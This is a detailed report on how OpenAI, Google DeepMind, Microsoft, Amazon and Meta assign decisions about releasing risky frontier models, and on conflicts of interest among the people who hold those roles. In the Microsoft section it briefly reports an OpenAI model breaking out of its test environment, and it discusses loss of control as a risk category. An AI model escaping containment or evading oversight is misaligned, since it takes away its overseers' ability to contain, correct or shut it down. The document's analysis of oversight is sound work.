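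The main criticism of the committee is that most of its members also help to govern the company they oversee. Until Christiano joined, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. D'Angelo, for example, might approve a business plan that depends on an autumn launch and then have to decide, as a committee member, whether to delay that launch. He would have to ignore the plan when making that decision, and annual training is a weak safeguard against wanting it to succeed.

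Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen made a broader version of the criticism when the agreements came out, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Kolter's later testimony about two formal requests for a delay weakens that claim, since the requests are some evidence of control. It doesn't remove the concern about divided loyalties, which is greatest when a delay would be expensive.

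In public, Kolter has discussed the committee's powers more than its membership. He told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed the authority the committee already had, and that it could request delays "until certain mitigations are met". This answers critics who think the committee is powerless, but not those who doubt that members who are also company directors will use its powers when it matters.

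Some overlap is arguably useful, because directors who sit on both boards know the company's plans in detail and can raise a safety problem before management commits to a date. A committee made up only of outsiders might learn of the problem too late and find it harder to persuade anyone. Kolter's observation rights are meant to give him that knowledge without a director's duties to the company, and Christiano is now an observer too. If observers can learn enough to do the job, there is less reason for the other committee members to sit on both boards.

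If the earlier members have all stayed, Christiano's arrival reduces the share of members who sit on both boards to three of five. Those three could still outvote Kolter and Christiano if the committee decides by majority, but its voting rules are not public.

The committee's members are also all part-time and have little visible staff support. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, he co-signed Not For Private Gain's review, which found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company.

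California requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the last word if they disagree. Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not think the Foundation needs such staff. Asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, so he may not have been thinking of oversight. But without staff of their own, Kolter and his colleagues depend largely on the company's employees to tell them what its models can do.

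## Google DeepMind's safety councils and their leaders

Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds the Gemini models, has two internal safety councils. Lila Ibrahim and Helen King have co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), which reviews research, projects and models. Shane Legg has led the AGI Safety Council, which studies the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. In February 2025 Google's framework named both councils among the bodies that could approve its response to a dangerous model, but Google removed the names that September. A year later it was moving King's team of about 90 people into the division that handles its lobbying. No public source shows whether King still co-chairs the RSC.

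### How the Responsibility and Safety Council works

The RSC is probably the older council. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), written before the summit, says the RSC had held regular review meetings for more than five years, so it dates from 2018 or earlier. Its members were a rotating set of senior leaders from across DeepMind's teams.

Before the RSC reviewed a model, the Responsible Development and Innovation team talked to the researchers who wanted to build or update it. If the model might pose risks, the team and the researchers wrote an Ethics and Safety Assessment, which set out the risks, benefits and planned protections, and revised it as the model developed. The RSC read the assessment and the test results, then recommended whether to continue developing or release the model, and on what conditions.

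In 2023 the RSC therefore had only an advisory role. Google DeepMind did not specify who received its recommendations or who could reject them. The council judged work against Google's AI Principles, a general code of conduct from 2018, so its remit was much wider than severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks.

Google also had a company-wide Responsible AI Council above DeepMind, which included senior executives and assessed "novel and high-risk issues" in developing and deploying models. DeepMind did not explain which cases would go from its own council to the company-wide one.

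### The powers the councils gained in 2025

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as a way to prepare for risks beyond those of current models. Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, gives the clearest account of the councils' role (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The framework relies on Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. Each has an alert threshold set below it to give early warning. When a model crossed an alert threshold, staff had to assess how close it was to the critical level and write a response plan, which could put deployment or further development on hold.

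Version 2.0 of the framework required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to review and approve the plan. It gave three examples: the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the company-wide Google Trust & Compliance Council. The councils could therefore make decisions as well as recommendations.

The AGI Safety Council had the broadest role. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) described it as analysing AGI risk and recommending safety measures. Under version 2.0 of the framework, it could also approve response plans, and it periodically reviewed how Google carried out the framework. It might therefore end up reviewing its own approvals.

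The "and/or" wording did not specify how the councils divided the work. It allowed Google to treat one council's approval as enough, and the framework had no rule for disagreements. For example, if a Gemini model had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, the RSC might have wanted a delay that the Trust & Compliance Council thought unnecessary. A company-wide body would probably have prevailed over a divisional one, but Google never put that in writing.

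Version 2.0 also required a safety case for any model that reached a critical level. A safety case is an argument, backed by tests, that the protections have made the risk acceptable. Google could make the model generally available only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" had found the safety case adequate. Version 2.0 did not name the body.

### Who decides under the current framework

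Google DeepMind removed the three councils from its framework in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published on 22 September 2025. That version assigns the review of safety cases to an unnamed "appropriate governance function", as does *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, the latest known version. Google's published rules therefore no longer identify the council that reviews a model at a critical level.

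Suppose Google has trained a new Gemini model. Before its first release outside the company, staff test whether it could help people with modest resources cause severe harm with a biological weapon. They give the model extra tools and computing power to better approximate what a determined user could achieve with it. The result crosses the alert threshold, so staff study the risk further, with outside experts if necessary, and write a response plan.

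Version 2.0 required a council to approve that plan, but version 3.1 does not. This could matter because one permitted response is to change the alert threshold itself, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. That may be sensible when a test has proved too sensitive, but a second group should probably check the decision.

If further study shows that the model has reached the critical level, staff build protections, try to break them, and estimate the remaining risk. They add a safety case and send everything to the governance function, which decides whether that risk is acceptable. The function can consider whether other public models are just as capable and less well protected, much as Anthropic does when it considers marginal risk. If staff later make an important change to the safety case, for example after an incident, the function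 reviews it again.

In some ways this review is stronger than the one in version 2.0. It now covers releases to limited groups of outsiders as well as general availability. Models that could greatly speed up AI research must also go through the review before Google's own employees use them for high-risk work. Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. A model at one of these levels needs an assessment of its remaining risk but no safety case.

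Google can skip the full capability assessment for small releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, provided the governance function accepts the risk.

Control over development is weaker. Both later versions omit version 2.0's sentence about putting further development on hold. For misuse risks, version 3.1 requires deployment protections only before external release, "not internal deployment or further development". The only condition that also applies to development is adequate security for the model's weights. OpenAI's framework is stricter about development for models at its Critical level.

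Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework has a new one-paragraph section on governance. Google writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and that there are legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating a problem. The section names no council, chair or officer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, lists the tracked levels and a higher security standard as the two main changes in this version, and does not include the governance section.

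Google's reason for removing the names is not known. It may have wanted to reorganise its committees without rewriting the framework each time. But the removal means outsiders get no notice when the people making the decision change. Their identity matters because, as Google DeepMind concedes, its risk assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

The councils may well still do this work. Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* still described both in about March 2026, six months after the framework stopped naming them. According to the page, the RSC evaluates research, projects and collaborations, and the AGI Safety Council works with the RSC to guard against extreme risks from future systems. The two councils are the obvious candidates to be the "governance function", at least for cases that DeepMind handles itself, though Google no longer promises that they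 are.

### The leaders and their other posts

| Body | Leader | Other post | In the role by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Lila Ibrahim, co-chair | Chief operating officer of Google DeepMind | April 2025 |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Helen King, co-chair | Senior director of responsibility in April 2025; vice president by about March 2026 | April 2025 |
| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind | April 2025 |
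| Google Trust & Compliance Council | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The dates in the table come from Dragan and colleagues, who named all three leaders on 2 April 2025. They are the latest each person could have started, and the actual start dates may be years earlier. Google is not known to have published an appointment date for any of the three. It is also unclear when Google set up the AGI Safety Council, which existed by February 2025.

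King's two jobs overlap the most. She leads staff who test Gemini for dangerous abilities, and she has co-chaired the council that reviews DeepMind's models. This gives the council a chair who knows the evidence well. But a reviewer also has to notice when the tests are too weak, and King would then be criticising her own team.

Ibrahim's post raises a more familiar problem, because a chief operating officer normally helps keep an organisation's plans on schedule, and a recommendation to delay a model would upset those plans. But colleagues would find it hard to ignore a council led by such a senior executive.

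Legg has a researcher's interest in building AGI and a founder's attachment to the company. In the April 2025 post, he and his co-authors also argued that people must take seriously, and prevent, "even a small possibility of harm" from such a powerful technology.

Google has claimed little independence for either council. It calls the RSC an "internal review group" and has emphasised the range of teams on it rather than its independence from the people who build the models. OpenAI, by contrast, called its Safety and Security Committee independent.

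Three other people may have had a part in these decisions, but the evidence is thin.

Anca Dragan is the first named author of both the 2024 post that launched the framework and the 2025 post on AGI. She helped shape DeepMind's safety policy, or at least explain it. Her exact title is unconfirmed, as is whether she has duties on Gemini or holds a council seat that would give her a designated safety decision role.

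Tom Lue spoke for version 2.0 when it came out. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) gives his title as general counsel and head of governance. He was thus responsible for both DeepMind's legal interests and at least part of its governance. These jobs usually fit together well, but a lawyer protecting the company may want to keep a worrying test result confidential when good governance would favour sharing it. It is not known whether Lue sat on either council.

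Kent Walker, who has long led Google's Global Affairs division, is the third. Some unconfirmed accounts describe him as leading a company-wide AI review council. Google's documents refer to a Responsible AI Council in 2023 and a Trust & Compliance Council in 2025, but it is unclear whether the second replaced the first. The chairs of both are unconfirmed.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

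On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, would no longer run the division day to day. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president. He reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis put him in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers. He remained Google's chief AI architect. He was already leading work on Gemini 4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams* (2026).

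Neither man is known to have held a seat on either safety council, so the change did not directly end anyone's term in a designated role. It could still affect the councils. If the RSC's recommendations go to the head of the division, as would be natural, they now go to the person directly in charge of Gemini and its app. Hassabis had a similar conflict of interest, since he ran the division that built Gemini, but as a founder and Nobel laureate he might have found it easier than his successor to defend an unpopular delay to Pichai.

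Kavukcuoglu also took over under pressure to move faster. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and that several leading researchers had left for competitors. Some employees had publicly resigned over an April agreement that let the US military use Google's technology. In his message, Pichai wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work". Neither his message nor Hassabis's mentions the RSC, the AGI Safety Council or their leaders.

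DeepMind did not get a new chief executive. Three of its engineers told Fortune (2026) that Google was partly absorbing the lab and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Three anonymous engineers may not represent the whole division, but the new title fits their account, since a senior vice president who reports to Pichai looks much like the head of any other Google division.

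Both councils are DeepMind bodies made up of DeepMind leaders. If Google makes more of DeepMind's decisions elsewhere in the company, the councils may see fewer of them, even if their powers stay the same.

### The responsibility team's move to Global Affairs

Three weeks later, news emerged that Google was moving the AI Responsibility team from DeepMind to Global Affairs, which handles Google's lobbying, public policy and government relations. Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* had seen the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian-language report, adds that Google expected to complete the move in early September.

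The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also studies how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically. So the move affected people who produce evidence for safety decisions as well as staff who write policy.

Some of them objected, telling managers that the change would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to move to research groups instead. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports a related worry, that the team would be less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* lists much the same concerns. These accounts probably all go back to the *Journal*'s article, so they should count as one report. The *Journal*'s article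 is fairly good evidence because it rests on a company email and staff complaints to managers.

According to the Russian report, King tried to reassure them that the team's work would not change and that it would keep its access to DeepMind, its computing resources and its number of staff. She added that publishing research outside the company would remain important. Google said it wanted to combine its AI safety and responsibility teams to give them more influence over models and products.

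The objections about access and about independence need separate answers, because the move could affect them differently.

Access to new model versions is the more practical problem. Under version 3.1 of the framework, staff check a model's abilities at several points, typically after a round of later training. Testers in another division depend more on the developers to tell them when a new version is ready. Kavukcuoglu's division presumably controls access, so a public commitment from him to provide it would be worth more than a promise from King to insist on it. No such commitment from him is known.

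In April 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* said this would put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled" and make accountability clearer. These may not have been the same people as King's team, but the reasoning applies equally to them. If Google still believes it, the 2026 move had a drawback that the company has not acknowledged. Only weeks before that move, OpenAI had done the opposite by merging its safety teams with research.

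The effect on independence is less obvious. The team became more independent in one respect, because its testers no longer belong to the division responsible for finishing Gemini.

But Global Affairs has interests of its own. Suppose King's team finds that a Gemini model gives a novice real help in making a toxin, just as colleagues in Global Affairs are telling lawmakers that a strict testing law is unnecessary. The finding would undermine their argument. Even without suppressing it, a manager could do harm by asking for one more check before circulating it or suggesting a milder summary. King's assurance about publication therefore matters, and outsiders can partly test it by watching whether the team keeps publishing results unflattering to Google.

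Google has put ethics reviewers in Global Affairs before. In 2022 it moved a team called RESIN into the division's compliance unit, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a weak source because it is an unofficial copy of a magazine report. Google said the move would make governance more centralised, but some team members feared that their work would shift from preventing harm to consumers towards protecting Google. The report gives no case in which this happened, so it is better evidence that staff distrust such moves than that the moves do damage.

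### Whether the councils changed too

No public source shows that the councils' chairs or powers changed with the move. The press accounts cover King's team but not the RSC. Whether she is still co-chair is also unconfirmed, since the last evidence is a DeepMind web page from about March, before either reorganisation.

If King has stayed, the RSC has a co-chair who works outside DeepMind, a change from 2023, when DeepMind described the council as made up of its own senior leaders. She might bring an outsider's distance to its meetings, or the concerns of the policy division. If she has left, Ibrahim may be chairing alone, or Google may have appointed someone without announcing it. Ibrahim's position has also not been confirmed since the change of leadership.

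The AGI Safety Council was probably less affected. Legg works at DeepMind, and there is no sign that he or his council moved. But if the council relied on King's staff for evidence about biological or nuclear risks, that evidence now comes from another division.

The company-wide council could be the most important part of this structure. If Walker leads it, and he still ran Global Affairs when King's team arrived, he would oversee both the people who test Gemini and a body that may decide whether the results are acceptable. Neither condition is confirmed, and Google could clear them up by naming the chair.

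Google did not have to change its framework for any of this, because the phrase "appropriate governance function" fits the arrangements both before and after September. If the framework had named the RSC, Google might have had to explain whether the council still had the same chairs and the same evidence. Google has promised to review the framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027, but it has not promised to restore the councils' names.

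## Safety decision roles at Microsoft and Amazon

At Microsoft and Amazon, senior executives decide whether a frontier model is safe to release, rather than a dedicated safety officer. Microsoft leaves the decision to the "Executive Officers" responsible for its AI governance programme, probably its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Amazon leaves it to "senior leadership", which probably includes Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of building its models. Neither company names these people in its framework, so matching them to the roles relies partly on inference.

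| Office in the framework | Holder | Part in the decision | Other responsibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Executive Officers | Probably Brad Smith and Kevin Scott | Decide on deployment | Smith is vice chair and president; Scott is chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI |
| Microsoft: Chief Responsible AI Officer | Natasha Crampton | Reviews changes to the framework | Responsible AI policy across the company |
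| Amazon: senior vice president for the model team | Peter DeSantis | Receives warnings; probably shares in the decision | AI models, custom chips and quantum computing |
| Amazon: Chief Security Officer | Steve Schmidt was the last known holder; unconfirmed for 2026 | Receives warnings; may share in the decision | Security across the company |
| Amazon: legal counsel | Unconfirmed | Receives warnings; may share in the decision | Unconfirmed |

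### Microsoft's Executive Officers

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff test the company's most advanced models in two stages. They first screen a model with general benchmarks for skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. They do this several times during development and at least every six months. If a model shows frontier abilities, they test it more closely for particular dangers and rate each one low, medium, high or critical.

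Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards. If the rating is high or critical, staff must add protections that lower it to medium or below. They send the results to the Executive Officers with a recommendation, in which they must argue that the protections are adequate and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

Microsoft's Executive Officers "(or their delegates) will make the final decision" on release. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, so they are responsible for the quality of the tests as well as the release. The first version, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), used the same wording, so the revision did not change who decides.

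Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, published on 1 September 2026, provides the best clue to who these officers are. Smith and Scott lead the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly to oversee the governance programme. The other members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the rest of the business. Smith and Scott are therefore the most likely Executive Officers, but Microsoft has not confirmed this, and the term could also include the chief executive, Satya Nadella.

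The delegates could matter as much as the executives, because Microsoft sets no limits on who can act for Smith and Scott. They could delegate to Crampton, who works on responsible AI full-time, or to an executive whose own division built the model. But they may well have time to make the framework's decisions themselves. Microsoft staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review in the year to June 2026, and few of these can have been new frontier models.

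Microsoft says the experts who decide whether to bring in outside evaluators are independent of the team developing the model, but it does not claim that the Executive Officers are independent of the business. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee hears regularly from the company's responsible AI leaders, but the framework does not give it explicit power to stop a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

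### Crampton, Bird and Suleyman

Crampton has been Chief Responsible AI Officer since at least September 2024, when she and Smith signed a Microsoft blog post about global AI governance. She still had the title two years later. The framework requires her to review any change to Microsoft's practices before the company adopts it, but does not give her an explicit veto over changes or any part in decisions on particular models. Her position therefore barely qualifies as a designated safety decision role, unless Smith and Scott have made her their delegate.

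She probably has more influence through the Office of Responsible AI. Its staff oversee "Sensitive Uses", meaning systems that could seriously injure people, restrict their human rights or affect their legal status or chances in life. They handled more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026. Since 2025 the office has also run a programme that advises product teams on new abilities before Microsoft has formal rules for them. Most of this work concerns how customers use AI, though. A model that could help build a biological weapon would instead go through the frontier framework.

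Sarah Bird's title, chief product officer for responsible AI, resembles Crampton's, but under the framework her position has no part in the decision. In Mint's *Microsoft says regulatory oversight of AI essential*, published in June 2026, she said Microsoft had made its corporate AI policies "more high-level" so that engineering teams could innovate within them. This is practical for a company with thousands of AI features, but it leaves more of the interpretation to the people who want to launch those features.

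Steph Ballard, Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, helps set baseline security requirements for the teams building AI and studies frontier risks, according to UW iSchool's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026). She may shape the safeguards on a model without having a formal say in its release.

Mustafa Suleyman is chief executive of Microsoft AI, the division that develops the company's own models. According to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), Ali Farhadi leads the Superintelligence team, which builds frontier models with the long-term aim of making Microsoft self-sufficient. The framework gives neither man a part in the final decision. Suleyman is responsible for building a good model and the Executive Officers for releasing it. The roles are separate on paper, but Scott also has a senior AI job, and it is unclear how closely that job ties him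 to Suleyman's work.

On 15 October, Suleyman told staff that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the computing power, according to a Business Insider report cited in Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. The claims concern the model after pre-training, the first stage of development, and are based on Microsoft's private tests.

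In November he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability (Abhijith, 2026, *Really, really nervous*), while his company was racing to reach the frontier. Microsoft's framework rates a model as critical if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Microsoft could release such a model only after staff found protections that lowered the rating to medium, and it is hard to see what those would be.

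### A Microsoft model with dangerous cyber skills

Suppose Suleyman's division trains a new model that does very well in the first screening. Closer testing shows that it could help someone with modest skills carry out a highly destructive cyberattack, so staff rate its risk as high. The developers train it to refuse such requests, add monitoring for abuse, and propose releasing it only to trusted customers at first. Staff then test it again and lower the rating to medium.

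The file then goes to Smith and Scott, if they are the Executive Officers. Smith oversees Microsoft's legal and policy work and would have to defend the release to governments if it went wrong, so he has reason to be cautious. Scott is responsible for the company's technology and may see the downsides of a delay more clearly. Both also help lead a company that wants to depend less on OpenAI. They can reject the recommendation even though the model now has an acceptable rating, because they must also decide whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

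If the protections had not lowered the rating, Microsoft would have had to pause both development and deployment until it found better ones. This requirement is firmer on development than Google's current framework.

The decision would be harder if the danger were loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the framework in February 2026 but did not set risk levels for either. It is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Smith and Scott would therefore have no threshold to apply if a model broke out of its test environment, as an OpenAI model did in July.

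Microsoft may fill part of this gap with its draft Humanist Code of Conduct, which forbids models from evading human oversight. It opened a six-week public consultation on the draft in September and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). The code describes how a model should behave, but someone still has to decide what happens when a model breaks it.

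Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, its general-purpose reasoning model, first to a small group of customers and then in public preview in August 2026. Microsoft says the main dangers its developers considered were harmful content, cyber misuse and agentic risks, which come from models that act on their own. It is unconfirmed who approved the release or how the model was rated under the frontier framework.

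### The Deployment Safety Board shared with OpenAI

Microsoft also sells other developers' models. Its framework mainly covers its own models, but it requires screening of another developer's model if Microsoft has retrained it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft offers unchanged through Azure, its cloud service, therefore probably falls outside the framework, though Microsoft's general AI rules still apply.

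Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. Its membership is unconfirmed, and so are the voting rules that would show whether one company could block the other.

The best-known account of the board comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI staff believed that this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

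Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, but Microsoft's correction supports his main point. The tests were small, so the direct harm was probably limited. They are more worrying for what they suggest about the review process, because a board cannot delay a launch it does not know about, even if it has the formal power to do so.

It is unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft's 2026 framework does not mention it, but this is weak evidence that the board no longer exists, since the framework deals mainly with Microsoft's own models.

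A joint board would also be awkward now that the companies compete. Suleyman told staff in October that Microsoft had compared its model with OpenAI's, and Mint reports that Microsoft drew on technical information it had about OpenAI's models. Board members would learn even more about a competitor's unreleased models. But Microsoft still has good reason to want an early review, because it sells OpenAI's models to its customers and owns a stake in OpenAI that could be worth more than $100 billion.

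OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now halt OpenAI's releases on its own. This power does not fully replace a joint board, because Microsoft ran the test at issue in India.

### Amazon's senior leadership

Amazon has a simpler framework, with one threshold for each of three dangers. A model crosses the first if it would let a non-expert reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the second if it helps a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. It crosses the third if it would fully automate the research and development behind models that pose severe risks. The framework was public by March 2025, when METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared it with other developers' frameworks.

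When a model crosses a threshold, the team that tested it must report this to senior leadership. The report goes to the senior vice president for the model development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews the plan for safeguards, approves the safeguards, and studies the results of a second round of tests as part of a "go/no-go decision" on the launch.

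Amazon does not define "senior leadership", so the three people who receive the report may be the whole group or part of a larger one that includes the chief executive, Andy Jassy. Either way, the executive whose staff built the model probably has a say in whether it is safe to release. Microsoft at least assigns the decision to the people who run its governance programme.

Sending the report to three people is a useful protection because the head of the model team cannot keep a bad result private when the security chief and a lawyer also have it. But the framework has no rule for resolving a disagreement among the three, and it does not specify which part of the company the testers work in. If they work for the senior vice president who heads the model team, they must decide whether to report problems that would inconvenience their own boss the most.

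The commitment also covers only public release. Amazon tests models during training but does not promise to stop training a model that crosses a threshold or to keep its own employees from using it. The governance section gives the board of directors no role.

The legal role is the hardest to match to a person. "Legal counsel" could mean Amazon's most senior lawyer or a lawyer assigned to the model team, and the two would have very different standing in a disagreement with a senior vice president.

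### From Prasad to DeSantis

Rohit Prasad led Amazon's work on artificial general intelligence when the company adopted the framework, so he was probably the first senior vice president to receive these reports. DeSantis took over the models around the end of 2025, but the exact dates of the handover and of Prasad's departure from Amazon are unconfirmed. DeSantis was in charge by June 2026, when Stan (2026) described him as the company's AI chief in *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*.

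The change did not require a new framework, because the role belongs to whoever runs the model team, but it gave the holder more to deliver. By December 2026 DeSantis was senior vice president for foundational AI, custom silicon and quantum computing, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Amazon runs its models on its own Trainium chips, so delaying a model could also mean he loses a chance to show customers what the chips can do.

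DeSantis had also set himself a public target in June, when he admitted that Amazon's models "haven't been at the frontier" and said he hoped to close the gap in a year. The following month Business Insider, citing unnamed sources, reported that Amazon had begun to retire most of its Nova models. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026) relays that report and lists the high-end Premier and Omni models among them. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, wrote that Amazon was concentrating on a single new frontier model, due at its re:Invent conference in the autumn. This left DeSantis much less room to delay a model than if he had several in development and could launch another instead.

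### Ergo and the choice to publish weights

At re:Invent in December, Amazon presented Ergo, a model for software development and for agents that carry out tasks in business systems. Amazon published the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it outside Amazon's control.

Suppose DeSantis's staff build a successor model for the next conference. In a controlled trial, people with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking use it to find serious new flaws in software and automate attacks on them, which a similar group cannot do with ordinary tools. The model has therefore crossed the cyber threshold, and the testers tell DeSantis, the security chief and the lawyer. DeSantis's developers add filters that block dangerous requests, and a second round of tests shows the filters work well.

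Senior leadership now has to decide whether to launch. The security chief, who is also responsible for protecting Amazon's own systems, might be happy to offer the model through Amazon's cloud service, where staff can watch for abuse and improve the filters. Publishing the weights is much riskier because people who run their own copies can remove the filters and retrain the model, and Amazon cannot recall those copies if it later discovers a problem. DeSantis might still prefer to publish, because businesses like models they can customise. The framework has no separate test for open-weight models, so the group would have to decide how much more protection to demand.

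It is unconfirmed whether Ergo crossed any threshold or who approved its release. This matters because Ergo seems to be good at programming. PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026) reports that in Amazon's published results, Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But DeSantis said Ergo fell short of the latest closed models in Amazon's internal evaluations.

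OpenAI rated Astra critical for cyber capability. Ergo's higher programming score is a good reason to look closely at its cyber results, though it doesn't mean Ergo is equally dangerous, since writing software and attacking it are different skills. In its framework, Amazon promises to publish information about safety evaluations with each frontier model launch.

Like Microsoft, Amazon sells other developers' models, but its framework covers only those it develops itself. At the same conference, Sam Altman announced that eligible Amazon customers could use OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, and said OpenAI planned to offer its successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, through Amazon on launch day. DeSantis and his colleagues have no stated role in deciding whether GPT-6.2 Cyber is safe, and a same-day launch would leave Amazon little time to find problems unless OpenAI gave it early access.

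## Safety decision roles at Meta and xAI

Two positions at Meta carry the authority to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release, and both are in the division that builds the models. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, holds the senior one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has promised since February 2025 to appoint "risk owners" but has not publicly named any, and its framework does not specify who approves a release. Dan Hendrycks, the person most often associated with safety at xAI, is an outside adviser.

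| Office | Holder | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: Chief AI Officer | Alexandr Wang, since June 2025 | Sets a model's risk level with the director; approves releases |
| Meta: Director of Alignment and Risk | Probably Summer Yue; unconfirmed | Sets the risk level with Wang; runs the tests and safeguards |
| xAI: risk owners | None named | Reduce the risks assigned to them and watch for incidents |
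| xAI: office that approves releases | None in the framework | |
| xAI: safety adviser | Dan Hendrycks, from July 2023; unconfirmed for late 2026 | None in the framework |

### How Meta's authority moved to Wang

Meta's first framework dates from early 2025. The *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* divides the work into three stages: plan, evaluate and mitigate, and decide. A central review process was meant to keep "senior decision-makers" involved, but Meta did not specify who they were.

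Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. He joined Meta in June 2025 as its first chief AI officer, according to *Alexandr Wang*, his profile on the company's website. That summer Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put the existing model, product and research teams into a new division led by Wang, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's memo explaining what Alexandr Wang will be running at Meta*. Meta later split these teams into specialised groups, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*.

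The reorganisation did not formally give Wang a safety role, because the framework then in force named no office. Meta gave him one on 8 April 2026, when it announced a replacement framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new rules, the executive who leads model development also decides whether the models are safe. Amazon's framework probably has a similar effect, but Meta put the arrangement in writing.

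No later departure is known to have changed this. The most prominent person to leave was Yann LeCun, Meta's long-serving chief AI scientist, around the end of 2025. He had no stated part in either framework, so his departure left no safety decision role empty.

### What Wang and the director decide

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff usually start by testing a version of the model without its safety protections. Wang and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to assign one of three risk levels.

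- **Moderate or lower.** The model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophes Meta has analysed, which involve cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.
- **High.** It could contribute to one after release. Meta must add protections that lower the risk to moderate before launch.
- **Critical.** It could contribute to one while still in development, or it would make a catastrophe possible in a way that Meta cannot prevent in the planned release. Meta may continue developing it only after bringing the risk down.

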